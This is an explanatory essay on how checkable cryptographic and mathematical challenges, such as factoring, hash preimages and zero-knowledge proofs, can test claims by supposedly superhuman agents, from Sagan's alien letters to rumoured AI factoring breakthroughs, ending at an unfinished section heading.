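# Using cryptographic challenges to check the claims of a more powerful agent

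## How can anyone check an answer they could not have found?

A cryptographic challenge is a problem whose answer the person setting it can check quickly but could not feasibly find. Factoring a very large number is the standard example. Such problems, which cryptographers use to protect messages and confirm identities, can also test an agent that claims to be more capable than its testers, such as a supposed extraterrestrial, a quantum computer or an advanced AI system. If the agent produces the answer, the testers learn something about its abilities without having to trust its claims.

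The astronomer Carl Sagan described an informal version of this test in *The Demon-Haunted World*. People who believed they were in contact with extraterrestrials sometimes wrote to him and invited him to ask the visitors anything. He would ask for a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number larger than 2. Or he would ask about the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He never received a proof, though he nearly always got an answer to questions like "Should we be good?" Sagan concluded that one can deduce something from this difference, as he had when he told the same story in *The Burden of Skepticism* (1987).

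Any conclusion from the replies depends on two features of the Fermat question. When Sagan first published the story, nobody on Earth had a proof, so a letter-writer could not have supplied one unaided. Mathematicians could also have checked a short proof line by line, whatever its source. "Should we be good?" has neither feature, since any letter-writer can answer it and no procedure distinguishes a superhuman answer from an ordinary one. If no aliens were involved, we would expect the letter-writers to answer the moral question but not supply a proof, though we would expect the same if the aliens disliked mathematics.

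The theorem has since lost most of its value as a challenge. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a gap, and the repaired version came out in 1995. It runs to more than a hundred pages, which shows why the word "short" mattered in Sagan's request, since people can check an answer only if they have the time and patience to work through it.

In a footnote, Sagan suggested a contest for more questions whose answers no human knows but anyone would recognise, and he remarked that they are harder to think of outside mathematics. Bayblab's blog post *Ten Questions to Ask an Alien* (2010) took up the suggestion. Readers proposed the date and direction of a coming supernova, a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, the location of fossils in a particular valley on Mars, and the mass of the Higgs boson, which physicists measured two years later. People can check these answers,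 but only by waiting, building a laboratory, or flying to Mars. Another reader wanted to know how aliens reproduce, but nobody on Earth could confirm the answer. Some questions about history can also be checked. In *The Fine Art of Baloney Detection*, Sagan asked why channelers who claim to speak for Alexander the Great never give the exact location of his tomb, which someone could check by digging.

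### Finding and checking

Mathematics has an advantage here because checking an answer takes little work and leaves no room for opinion. Suppose someone wants the prime factors of 10403. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and the first success comes at the twenty-sixth prime, 101. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 101 × 103 = 10403.

With five digits the difference is a few minutes, but it grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 50-digit primes by the school method takes about 2,500 single-digit products, which is an afternoon's work with a pencil. Recovering those primes from their 100-digit product by trial division could take something like 10⁴⁸ divisions, which no computer will ever finish. Computers now routinely factor 100-digit numbers using better methods, but even with the best known methods on ordinary computers,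 the work of factoring grows far faster than the work of multiplying. The choice of number also matters, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular case. Anyone who notices that 10403 is one less than 102² gets both factors at once, since 102² − 1 = (102 − 1)(102 + 1).

The pair 101 and 103 is a *witness* for the claim that 10403 is not prime, meaning a piece of data that lets someone confirm the claim quickly. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, call the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers always have witnesses NP. More exactly, a type of question belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when some witness w makes V(x, w) accept. Both the length of w and the running time of V must stay below some fixed power of the length of x. Examples include "does this number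 have a factor between 2 and 102?" and "does this formal statement have a proof of fewer than 10,000 lines?", which is close to what Sagan was asking.

The definition doesn't guarantee a fast way to find w. The questions that a fast procedure can answer without being given w form a class called P. The most famous problem in the field is whether P equals NP, which would mean that whenever answers can be checked quickly, they can also be found quickly. Most researchers expect that the two are not equal. The definition also requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but for very large puzzles of that type, nobody knows a comparably short way to prove in every case that there is none.

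A tester needs slightly more than a problem in NP, because some NP problems are hard only in rare, contrived cases, and a tester must be able to produce hard cases on demand. Cryptographers therefore look for a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute on any input but infeasible to reverse on the output of a randomly chosen input, except with negligible probability. The usual candidate is multiplying two large random primes of similar length. Whoever chose the primes can reverse the multiplication at once because they already know the factors. Secret information that makes a hard problem easy for its holder is called a *trapdoor*. Whether the tester should have one is a question of challenge design.

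The word "candidate" is there because nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't factor quickly. That claim is a *hardness assumption*, an unproven belief that no feasible computation solves a given problem. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues discuss this assumption in *CAPTCHA*, the paper that set out the theory behind the distorted-word puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They write that the cryptographic community has agreed to assume that nobody can factor 1024-bit integers, which have about 309 digits, but they expect this assumption to fail at some point. Users can then move to 2048 bits.

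Their own puzzles rested on a weaker belief, that programs could not solve certain problems in artificial intelligence that people find easy, and their difficulty could not be adjusted in the same way. That belief has already proved wrong. *aCAPTCHA*, a 2026 paper on telling AI agents from people, reports that generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning broke the image ones. A hardness assumption describes what people currently know how to do, so it can go out of date.

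### Provers and verifiers

The *prover* makes a claim and tries to get it accepted, and the *verifier* decides whether to accept it. Here the prover is powerful and untrusted, and the verifier is weak and trusted. Von Ahn and colleagues add two conditions. The exchange must always end in "accept" or "reject", so a prover cannot win by talking forever. The prover may also know exactly how the verifier works, apart from the random choices the verifier makes during the test. A test that depends on a secret method is much weaker, particularly against an opponent cleverer than its designer.

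A good test provides two guarantees. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. *Soundness* means that the verifier will, with high probability, reject a false one. Both hold perfectly when the verifier checks the claim "10403 is not prime" by multiplying the factors the prover supplies. A prover who has the factors can always convince the verifier, and if the number were prime, no prover could do so, however capable, because no two smaller whole numbers would multiply to it.

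One correct factorization does not prove the claim "I can factor numbers of this size", because the prover might have guessed, the number might have been an easy one, or somebody might have leaked the answer. Repeating the test makes guessing less likely to succeed. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that if the best cheating program passes a test one time in ten, requiring it to pass twice in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. Honest provers may also fail sometimes, so the general rule has to handle both kinds of error. If honest provers pass with probability β and cheats with a lower probability η, repeating the test a number of times proportional to ln(1/ε)/(β − η)², with fresh random choices each time and a suitable pass mark, is enough to push both error rates below any chosen ε. Even a small gap between β and η is enough, though the test may then need many repetitions. Repetition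 does not help against a leak or a weakness in the problem itself, because the same trick will work every time.

Soundness is *statistical* if it holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, and *computational* if it holds only against provers with limited computing power. Computational soundness normally relies on a hardness assumption. An exchange of questions and answers with statistical soundness is an *interactive proof*, and a proof system with only computational soundness is an *argument*. The distinction matters to a verifier facing a stronger opponent because nobody has measured that opponent's computing power.

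### What "reverse Turing test" means

People sometimes call a test like Sagan's a reverse Turing test, but the phrase has several established meanings because there are several ways to reverse Alan Turing's imitation game. In the original game, a human judge converses with a machine and a person, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which.

In one kind of reverse Turing test, the judge is a machine. Many writers use the name for CAPTCHA, a program that tries to work out whether it is dealing with a person, and *aCAPTCHA* (2026) does too. The inventors of CAPTCHA deliberately avoided the phrase because they considered it misleading. *Dual Turing Test* (2025), which surveys the variants, uses the name for a different task, in which algorithms try to distinguish machine-written text from human writing.

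Solving a CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence that the solver is a person. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people with AI agents on two kinds of image-grid puzzle and found no statistically detectable difference in how well they did (p = 0.77). The order in which they clicked the tiles still distinguished the agents from people. The way a solver works through a puzzle may therefore still identify it, at least until somebody trains agents to click like people.

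The inventors of CAPTCHA called the phrase "reverse Turing test" misleading because it can also mean a game in which the players pretend to be a computer. People now do this outside games. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that people posing as bots had posted many of the most viral comments on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents alone. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher at the security company Wiz had obtained login details that would have let him pose as any agent on the site. *aCAPTCHA* proposes screening entrants to such sites with tasks that an AI agent can finish within a time limit and a person cannot.

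From here on, the phrase will mean only a test in which an agent must show that it can do *more* than a human, which is the sense that matters for Sagan's letters. That exam comes close, but it sets a limit on time, and speed is only one way to exceed people. Sagan wanted something that no person could have supplied, however much time they had.

### From Sagan's letters to the NP genie

N,N-dimethyltryptamine (DMT) is a fast-acting psychedelic, and some users come back from it convinced that they have met intelligent beings in another world. *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality* (Rodriguez, 2006), published in the Journal of Scientific Exploration in 2007, brought factoring to Sagan's problem by proposing it as a test of whether these beings exist outside the user's head. The volunteer memorises a number such as 23467,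 takes the drug, asks the beings for its prime factors during the five minutes or so in which such meetings happen, and tries to remember the reply. Remembering one factor is enough, because dividing 23467 by 31, for example, gives the other factor, 757.

Rodriguez recognises that a correct factor from one visit would have two possible explanations. Either the beings calculated it, or the drug expanded the volunteer's own powers of calculation. He therefore adds further versions of the test. In one, the volunteer asks the beings to hold back the answer until a second dose. Receiving it then would suggest that their world carries on while nobody is visiting it. In another, one volunteer gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a different volunteer tries to collect a factor of it. Rodriguez prefers this to having the beings pass on a simple message, which telepathy between the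 volunteers could explain. Asking for a factor only partly solves that problem, because a telepathic volunteer could pick up the number and then factor it.

Rodriguez wants a problem that no normal person, except perhaps a savant, could solve alone. But a sober adult with a pencil can factor 23467 in a few minutes, because it is divisible by 31, the eleventh prime. He kept the numbers short because people can hold only about seven items in mind, and presumably fewer while intoxicated. By his account, a single right answer would settle the matter, but a failure could mean that the volunteer was too intoxicated to ask, that the question did not get through, or that the beings do not share human mathematics. He did not report trying the method.

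*Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* (Alexander, 2015) turns the proposal into a short story and corrects its arithmetic. The narrator, who has read about Rodriguez's paper, takes DMT and asks a cactus person and a big green bat to factor a 100-digit number. They offer him universal love and transcendent joy instead. When he argues, the bat tells him to get out of the car, which stands roughly for his whole way of looking at things. He wakes up without the factors. The cactus person then asks the bat whether the answer was a certain pair of 50-digit primes, and the bat says it got the same. They had been able to factor the number all along, but the narrator mistook a test of their willingness for a test of their ability.

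The number is RSA-100, from a published list of factoring challenges. Mathematicians factored it in 1991, so the narrator could have looked up the answer, which may be a deliberate joke. In *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, Gwern worked out what a serious attempt would involve and ruled out the whole RSA list. Independent drug-beings are so unlikely to begin with that correct factors of a famous number would only persuade people that somebody had stolen the answers or hacked a computer. A convincing number would need about 800 digits, or perhaps 400 if the subject can show that nobody rigged it, and the subject would need about 30 hours of memory training. A gram of DMT cost roughly $130 in 2015 and makes about 19 doses. If a fifth of the trips lead to a meeting with a being, and the subject remembers to ask in a third or a quarter of those, one gram is enough for about one question.

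A few attempts would cost less than $1,000 in total, in 2015 dollars. The weakest figure in the estimate is probably the one-fifth chance of meeting the beings on each trip. Rodriguez gives one-fifth as the share of volunteers in a clinical study who reported such beings, usually after an injected dose. Gwern applies it to each smoked trip, while conceding that this is optimistic. He also calculates that after ten questions with no replies, someone who started with no opinion should still allow that the beings might answer up to 28% of the time. He did not go ahead with the test, noting that even $35 a question is too much on any sensible estimate of the odds that the beings exist.

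Yampolskiy (2012), in *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs*, imagines a lone inventor who has built a human-level AI and wants to prove it without letting anyone see the AI, for fear that governments or companies will steal it. Yampolskiy's solution, the SuperCAPTCHA, is a test made up of tasks that people can do, such as describing a picture, but too many for them to finish in the time taken. If a test needs 50 billion hours of human effort and the answers come back in one hour, the world's seven billion people could not have produced them, even working together. Nobody could check all the answers either, so human graders compare a random sample with what a person would have written. The method is modelled on the zero-knowledge proof, a protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that it has a proof while revealing nothing about it.

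The scheme lacks much of what made factoring attractive. Random checks often miss rare faults. If one description in a hundred is bad, a grader who checks a hundred of them will find nothing wrong about 37% of the time. Graders also have to judge the quality of the descriptions, whereas factors can be checked by multiplying them. Yampolskiy assumes that describing pictures requires general intelligence, but commercial models now do it routinely. Describing 100 billion pictures in two minutes, as in his example, would now mostly show that the agent had a lot of computing power. The volume of work could still rule out human help.

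*The NP genie*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives the most general version. His genie may answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence that makes the answer clear to every competent person who examines it, so nobody needs to trust the genie. He uses NP in what he calls its human sense, with evidence in place of a formal witness and competent people in place of the procedure V. He limits the genie to 1,000 characters of plain English. One could ask for the location of the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, a place to dig for intact dinosaur DNA, or a sketch of a solution to the P versus NP problem that experts could fill in. If the genie returns nothing, that means no such evidence exists, so Alexander's bat could not have stayed silent under these rules.

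This turns Sagan's footnote into a rule and extends the method well beyond arithmetic. When readers began proposing their own questions, Aaronson had to add that they must explain how anyone would verify the answer if that wasn't obvious. One commenter had already objected that a plan can look good to people without being good. A sunken aircraft is either at the given coordinates or it isn't, but "This plan is good for people" is an *open-ended claim*, meaning one with no agreed formal statement and no agreed procedure for settling it.

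People often most want a superior intelligence's help with open-ended claims. Alexander's narrator tells the bat that if it factors the number, people will accept that this place is real and important, and will then come and listen to what it has to say about universal love. He assumes that people who trust the bat's arithmetic will also trust its message. People do extend trust in this way, as when they take a physicist's hunch seriously because her calculations have always been right. But a correct factorisation is evidence that the bat can factor, or knows someone who can, and it is not obvious why that should make the bat wise about love, or honest. Does an agent's success on problems people can check give them any reason to believe its claims about things they can't?

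## How is a challenge built that only real power can pass?

Solving problems that people can check is evidence of an agent's power only if the agent had no easier way to get the answers. In a factoring challenge, a tester chooses a size, generates two primes, makes sure nobody can leak them, publishes their product with a deadline, and checks any answer by multiplying the submitted numbers. Real challenges have mostly gone wrong in the early steps.

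### How large a number?

The number has to be so large that no one without the claimed power can solve the challenge, including anyone who might be helping the prover. To judge this, the tester needs to know how the best ordinary method works and how quickly the computation it requires grows with the size of the number.

That method, the *general number field sieve*, looks for two squares that leave the same remainder on division by the number N. The shortcut that split 10403 used such a pair: 102² and 1² both leave 1, so their difference, (102 − 1)(102 + 1), is a multiple of 10403. Nobody can spot such a pair for a large N, so the sieve builds one. It collects billions of relations between products of small primes, then solves an enormous system of linear equations to find a selection in which every prime appears an even number of times. Multiplying the selected relations gives two squares,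 and about half of the pairs produced this way split N.

The running time is approximately

exp[ 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ]

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The exact formula adds a correction to this constant, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The cost rises faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, though more slowly than a true exponential.

Most factoring records come from a list of numbers that RSA Security began publishing in 1991. The company sold the RSA encryption system, in which each public key contains the product of two secret primes. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. That record lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a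 130-digit number on X followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 has 862 bits.

Anyone could confirm Lu's factor of RSA-260 with one division, before learning how he had found it or what it had cost. Lu first said he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had tried random primes until one worked. Six days later, he explained that he had run the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the work at about 4,900 GPU-days and the cost at about $414,000.

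Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. This was still the largest publicly confirmed factorization of an RSA number at the end of November. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped him adapt the sieving software to GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, with no significant improvement in the underlying algorithm.

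Without the correction term, the formula implies that a 2048-bit number is about 2 × 10¹¹ times harder to factor than an 829-bit one, and 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder than RSA-896. Scaling up Weis's 30 GPU-years gives about 10¹² GPU-years, so a million of his GPUs would need about a million years. The formula does fairly well when the numbers are close in size. It implies that a 1024-bit number is about 1,200 times harder than a 768-bit one, and the team that factored RSA-768 estimated 1,000 times, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The formula is less certain when the sizes are further apart. Cook's *New RSA number factored* uses different equations and gets a ratio of about 10¹⁰ between 2048 bits and RSA-260, where the simple formula gives 9 × 10¹⁰.

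Testers should leave a wide margin of difficulty, because estimates of how long a challenge will take can be far too high. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 to anyone who could read a message protected by a 129-digit number. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day, but volunteers read the message 17 years later.

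A large number can still be easier to factor if it has a special form. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists the 2012 factorisation of 2¹⁰⁶¹ − 1, which has 320 digits. This number is longer than RSA-896, but a faster version of the sieve exploits its simple structure. The primes must also not be too close together, or the trick that works on 10403 will factor their product. Choosing the primes at random avoids both problems.

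### Crown Sterling's small keys

In 2019 the company Crown Sterling claimed that patterns in the prime numbers let it break RSA. It refused to publish the method, saying that would be irresponsible. Schneier, in *The Doghouse*, called the company "complete and utter snake oil". Crown Sterling then staged a demonstration in which it broke two 256-bit keys in about 50 seconds on what it described as a standard laptop.

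*Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago* (Schneier, 2019) points out that nobody had ever considered 256-bit keys secure. They were too short even for RSA's 1991 list. Crown Sterling also claimed, without demonstrating it, that it could break 512-bit keys in five hours. Others had factored a 512-bit number in 1999, and Schneier thought their method would have taken less than five hours on modern machines. By the formula, a 2048-bit key needs about 10²¹ times as much work as a 256-bit key, or roughly 10¹⁵ years at the speed of the demonstration, though the formula is only a rough guide for numbers as small as 256 bits.

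Commenters who watched the video reported that the laptop was only a terminal for a rented 32-core server running CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve. If so, the demonstration showed only that the company could run existing software. Such a demonstration doesn't even need a large server. Heinrichs and Januszewski report in *cuda-mpqs* that they factored numbers of 110 and 120 digits, well beyond 256 bits, on consumer-grade hardware. They also factored a 512-bit number in July 2026.

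Schneier suggested that the company factor any number on the RSA list that nobody had yet factored. People would then take the company seriously, and it could still keep its method secret. Pointer (2023), in *Claims of factoring 2048-bit RSA*, suggested the same test when a scientist announced that he had broken RSA-2048 on a commercial phone. RSA-2048 is on the list, and no one has published its factors.

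### Who knows the factors?

A tester can make a new number by testing random odd 1024-bit numbers until two are prime, then multiplying those two. This takes seconds, because about one in 355 such numbers is prime and a computer can test whether a number is prime without factoring it. But the two primes are a trapdoor, and the tester now holds it, as does anyone who saw the primes or tampered with the program that chose them.

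A commenter on Schneier's post, Dave C., published the product of two 1024-bit primes and dared Crown Sterling to factor it. He had apparently generated the primes with a website's code, and another commenter warned that the site had the factors too. Dave C. then noticed that the code's test for primes used a very weak setting. A third commenter, Clive Robinson, argued that the dare would settle nothing. If the company answered quickly, people would suspect that Dave C. had told it the factors, and if it failed, it could blame his number. Publishing the factors afterwards would not help much, because a program can choose primes that look random but lie close to multiples of a secret number. Anyone who knows the secret has only a short list of candidates to try.

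The testers can destroy the trapdoor by publishing their code for inspection, running it on a machine with no network connection while observers watch, and then destroying the machine. Outsiders still have to trust that nobody made a copy. The testers can also split the trapdoor among several parties, using cryptographic protocols that let them generate a product together without any of them learning the factors.

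A simpler way to split the risk is to have several testers who distrust one another each publish a number, and have the prover factor them all. A leak from one tester then doesn't help with the other numbers. But each extra number adds less difficulty than the first, because some of the work on one carries over to others of the same size. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), AI agents at Google DeepMind found a batch method that cuts the average work for each additional 1024-bit key thirtyfold compared with earlier techniques.

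The deadline has to be long enough for an honest prover. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* describes a design for a quantum computer that would factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, using 22,593 quantum bits of a special kind. Nobody has built such a machine, but it would fail a test that allowed only an hour. The tester can allow a month, because ordinary computers would need millions of years.

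The challenge should also ask for the factors themselves, because a prover may be able to produce a decrypted message or a digital signature without them. In September 2026 researchers described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring, given enough earlier access to a device that applies the secret key to any number it receives. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the forgery took about 1,380 core-years for a 1024-bit key, while factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million. For a 2048-bit key, Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2⁹⁰ operations for the forgery and 2¹¹² for factoring. A tester who used the secret key to answer the prover's practice questions could therefore make the test much easier by accident.

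### Hashes and logarithms

Two other problems avoid the trapdoor. One is to reverse a *hash function*, a candidate one-way function that turns an input of almost any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. The tester can pick 256 bits at random and ask for a *preimage*, an input that hashes to them. Since the tester didn't compute those bits from an input, nobody has a preimage to leak.

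This works only if the hash is random. In November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a hash of an unpublished paper's title so that he could later prove he had seen the paper. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that less than an hour later someone posted a 16-word title that produced the same hash, and thanked Google's model Gemini. A title has to describe its paper, so there are far fewer plausible titles than possible hashes. SHA-3, the hash function Kobeissi used, was not at fault.

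A full preimage may also be too hard to be a useful test. Trying inputs at random takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and the best known quantum method still takes about 2¹²⁸, so even a large quantum computer would fail. The tester can make the problem easier by asking only for an input whose hash begins with a chosen number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. Bitcoin miners constantly compete at this task, which gives a public measure of what people can do. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd imagines an anonymous account that posts a valid new block header immediately after every Bitcoin block. Each header would have to build on a block that had just appeared, so nobody could have prepared it in advance.

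The *discrete logarithm* problem is to find the exponent x for which gˣ leaves a given remainder h when divided by a prime p. For p = 11, g = 2 and h = 9, the answer is 6, because 2⁶ = 64 = 5 × 11 + 9. With large numbers, x is slow to find but quick to check. The tester can again choose h at random, so nobody knows x beforehand, and a suitable g guarantees that x exists.

Demanding a discrete logarithm as well as a factorisation may add little protection against someone who has found a fast way to do one of them. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021), in *New factorization and discrete logarithm record computations*, stress how similar the sieves for the two problems are, so a breakthrough in one could well carry over to the other. The sieve doesn't work on the elliptic-curve version of the discrete logarithm problem, which is why Bitcoin can rely on keys of only 256 bits. A quantum computer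 would threaten all three problems.

The challenge must also be too large for an ordinary computer to solve. AAP's *Project Eleven Awards 1 BTC Q-Day Prize for Largest Quantum Attack*, a press release from April 2026, announces the recovery of a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on quantum hardware. The key had 32,767 possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in a moment. The recovered key would look the same either way, so checking whether the quantum computer did the work requires examining the experiment.

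### The Alien Challenge

The Bitcoin Pulse's *I built a cryptographic verification protocol for non-human intelligence claims* (2026) presents a website that uses hashes the way Sagan suggested using Fermat's theorem. The site takes a SHA-256 hash from a confirmed Bitcoin transaction and gives the visitor five minutes to supply a preimage. The author argues that a pass would have only three explanations: somebody has broken SHA-256, quantum computing has made an unforeseen leap, or something with abilities beyond our understanding has answered. Nobody has passed, and the author asks readers to look for flaws.

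A site that tests whether someone is an alien by asking for a preimage of a Bitcoin transaction's hash may have a serious flaw. The author doesn't say which of the transaction's hashes the site uses, but it is probably the transaction identifier. Bitcoin computes this by applying SHA-256 twice to the transaction's data, all of which is public. Anyone can apply SHA-256 to that data once to get a 32-byte string, which is a preimage of the identifier. A laptop can do this in well under a millisecond. If the site uses the identifier and accepts raw bytes as an answer, a competent human programmer can pass the test.

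Other hashes in a transaction have the same weakness. For example, some transactions contain the SHA-256 hash of a condition for spending the coins, and whoever wrote the condition knows the hash's input. A transaction's identifier depends only on the transaction, so the sender can compute it before sending anything. MEXC's *What If We Stopped Waiting and Built a Mailbox for Non-Human Intelligence?* (2026), which reprints the author's longer account, wrongly says that Bitcoin rules out preparation because the hash does not exist until miners add the transaction to a block.

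The paper argues at length that guessing would be hopeless, estimating that 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 2.3 × 10³⁵ years. At ten billion hashes per second each, they would need about 10⁵⁴ years. Neither figure matters if making the challenge also produces the answer. Flipping one bit of a new transaction's identifier fixes this, because the result is just as fresh and public but nobody has a preimage of it.

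### Proving the power without showing the method

In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor. Aaronson had repeated them on his blog, then struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026). Germany's cybersecurity agency began to look into the matter. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that twenty-one cryptographers formed a group to advise on disclosing a break in encryption. No company had claimed the result. A company that had such a method could prove it to everyone by publishing a factor of RSA-2048, but it might prefer to convince a few people first.

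In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, Yung (1990) imagines that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, announces a fast factoring algorithm but keeps it secret. To test the claim, cryptologists could send the agency random numbers and ask for the factors, but a dishonest cryptologist could send somebody else's public key and get the secret primes back. Yung's protocol prevents this by having both sides prove that they know the factors without revealing them.

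The challenge relies on the trick with two squares. If n is the product of two large primes, a square generally has four square roots when we keep only remainders on division by n. For n = 10403, the number 1 has the roots 1, 102, 10301 and 10402. Someone who knows the primes can find such roots easily. Anyone who can find them for arbitrary squares can also factor n, because two roots that are not plus and minus the same number give the factors. Here, the roots 102 and 1 give 102 − 1 = 101 and 102 + 1 = 103, which are the factors of 10403.

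Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that she knows the factors of n. Bob picks a random number, squares it, and sends Alice the remainder y. If Alice sent back a root, there would be an even chance that it differed from Bob's in the useful way, and Bob could then factor n himself. So she proves that she has a root x without showing it:

1. Alice picks a random number r and sends Bob the remainder of r².
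2. Bob flips a coin. If it lands heads, Alice sends r. If it lands tails, she sends the remainder of r × x.
3. Bob squares what he receives and checks that it matches r² or r² × y.

Without a root, Alice could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because if she had both answers, she could divide one by the other to get x. Bob therefore catches a cheating Alice half the time in each round, and her chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. Bob sees either a random number or x multiplied by a random number, and he can't learn anything about x from either. Before these rounds, Bob has to prove in the same way that he knows a root of y, so that he can't learn anything by sending numbers that aren't squares.

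In the full protocol, the verifier generates a random n and proves that it knows the factors, which shows that it has not copied someone else's key. The prover then proves that it knows them too. They repeat this with fresh numbers, and the verifier accepts if every proof succeeds. Yung assumes only that a prover without special power can factor fewer than half of the numbers. Such a prover has at most a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of passing k rounds, so twenty rounds are again enough to reduce its chance to one in a million. If the verifier allows some failures and accepts when three-quarters of the proofs succeed, Yung's bound on this prover's chance is e^(−k/16), and the same confidence takes about 220 rounds.

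Yung also noticed that a verifier testing a more powerful prover can't safely protect its own proofs with encryption that depends on factoring, because a prover who can factor could break it. The verifier therefore has to use a method that hides its secrets even from a prover with unlimited computing power.

His definition of success doesn't depend on how the prover gets its answers, which could come from an algorithm, a machine it doesn't understand, or a friend who has either. The protocol convinces only the person who takes part, because a verifier could fake a recording of the conversation without meeting the prover. That suits an agency that wants to warn its allies quietly, but Sagan's correspondents would have needed to convince everyone.

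### Nine divine signatures

In *Hypothetical Divine Signatures*, Diehl asks what a god could have put in an ancient scripture to convince a modern sceptic. His answer is mathematics that people can check but that no computer in the observable universe could have found. He proposes nine examples and says people could verify all of them, most of them easily, but only some of the examples hold up.

| Signature | What people could confirm | What would remain open |
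|---|---|---|
| The two prime factors of a 20,000-digit number | The factors are right | Whether the author began with the factors |
| The exact Ramsey number R(10,10), with a colouring | It is larger than the coloured network | Whether a larger colouring exists |
| A thousand zeros in π around position 10²⁰ | The digits there, with a huge effort | Nothing, but the claim is almost certainly false |
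| Eleven 12th powers that add up to a 12th power | The sum is right | Whether it is the smallest example |
| The longest run of a 20-state machine that halts | Nothing in practice | The whole claim |
| The most spheres that can touch a central one in 100 dimensions | At least that many fit | Whether more would fit |
| The millionth prime of the form 2ᵖ − 1 | Nothing in practice | The whole claim |
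| The first gap of 10,000 between primes | The gap is there | Whether an earlier one exists |
| A solution to a very hard equation in whole numbers | The solution is right | Nothing |

The sums of powers and the equation in whole numbers come closest to what Diehl wants, because arithmetic can confirm the answers and the author can't change the question to fit an answer. But Diehl overstates what solving such an equation would show when he says it would prove freedom from the limits of computation. No program can decide, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution. If a particular equation has one, though, a plain search will eventually find it, so the author might just have had a lot of time.

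The factoring verse gives both the large number and its factors, so an author could write it by choosing two 10,000-digit primes first and multiplying them. A modern computer could do this in an afternoon. The result would still be astonishing in a Bronze Age text, but producing it would take nowhere near the resources of the universe. The 1977 challenge that Diehl cites as a precedent differed because the testers chose the number and strangers had to factor it.

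Several other signatures are claims that something is the largest, the first or the exact value, which means that no better example exists. The Ramsey number R(10,10), for instance, is the smallest number of guests at which every party must include ten who all know each other or ten who are all strangers. One example of a party with no such group proves that R(10,10) is larger than that party, but establishing the exact value also requires proving that every possible party of the next size up has one. Similarly, a list of coordinates for an arrangement of spheres can prove that at least that many fit, but not that no other arrangement fits more.

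Even the part of the Ramsey claim that people can check takes more work than Diehl suggests. He describes testing every group of ten as a polynomial-time task that modern hardware handles easily, but his example has 1,000 points, which contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Testing them all at a billion groups per second would take eight million years. A cleverer program that built up one-coloured groups a point at a time, and abandoned each as soon as it failed, would probably finish in hours. "Polynomial" only describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so a tester still has to work out how long the check will take.

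No clever program would help with the 20-state machine. The *Busy Beaver* number for 20 states is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes before stopping, excluding those that never stop. Diehl suggests running the machine and counting, but that would show only how many steps one machine takes, not that every other machine that stops does so no later. The count would also never finish, since the number for just six states already exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

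The millionth prime of the form 2ᵖ − 1 has similar problems. People know only about fifty of these primes, so nobody could confirm that a given one was the millionth. By the usual estimate of how often they occur, the exponent p would itself have about 169,000 digits. The test Diehl proposes takes about p steps, so nobody could confirm that the number is prime either.

The challenge based on a thousand consecutive zeros in π fails for another reason. If the digits behave like random ones, the chance of such a run anywhere in the first 10²⁰ places is about 1 in 10¹¹⁸⁴ in base 16, where people can compute distant digits directly. Even a god could not truthfully report a run that isn't there, so the author would have to be able to change mathematics, as Diehl hints.

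### Rules for a challenge

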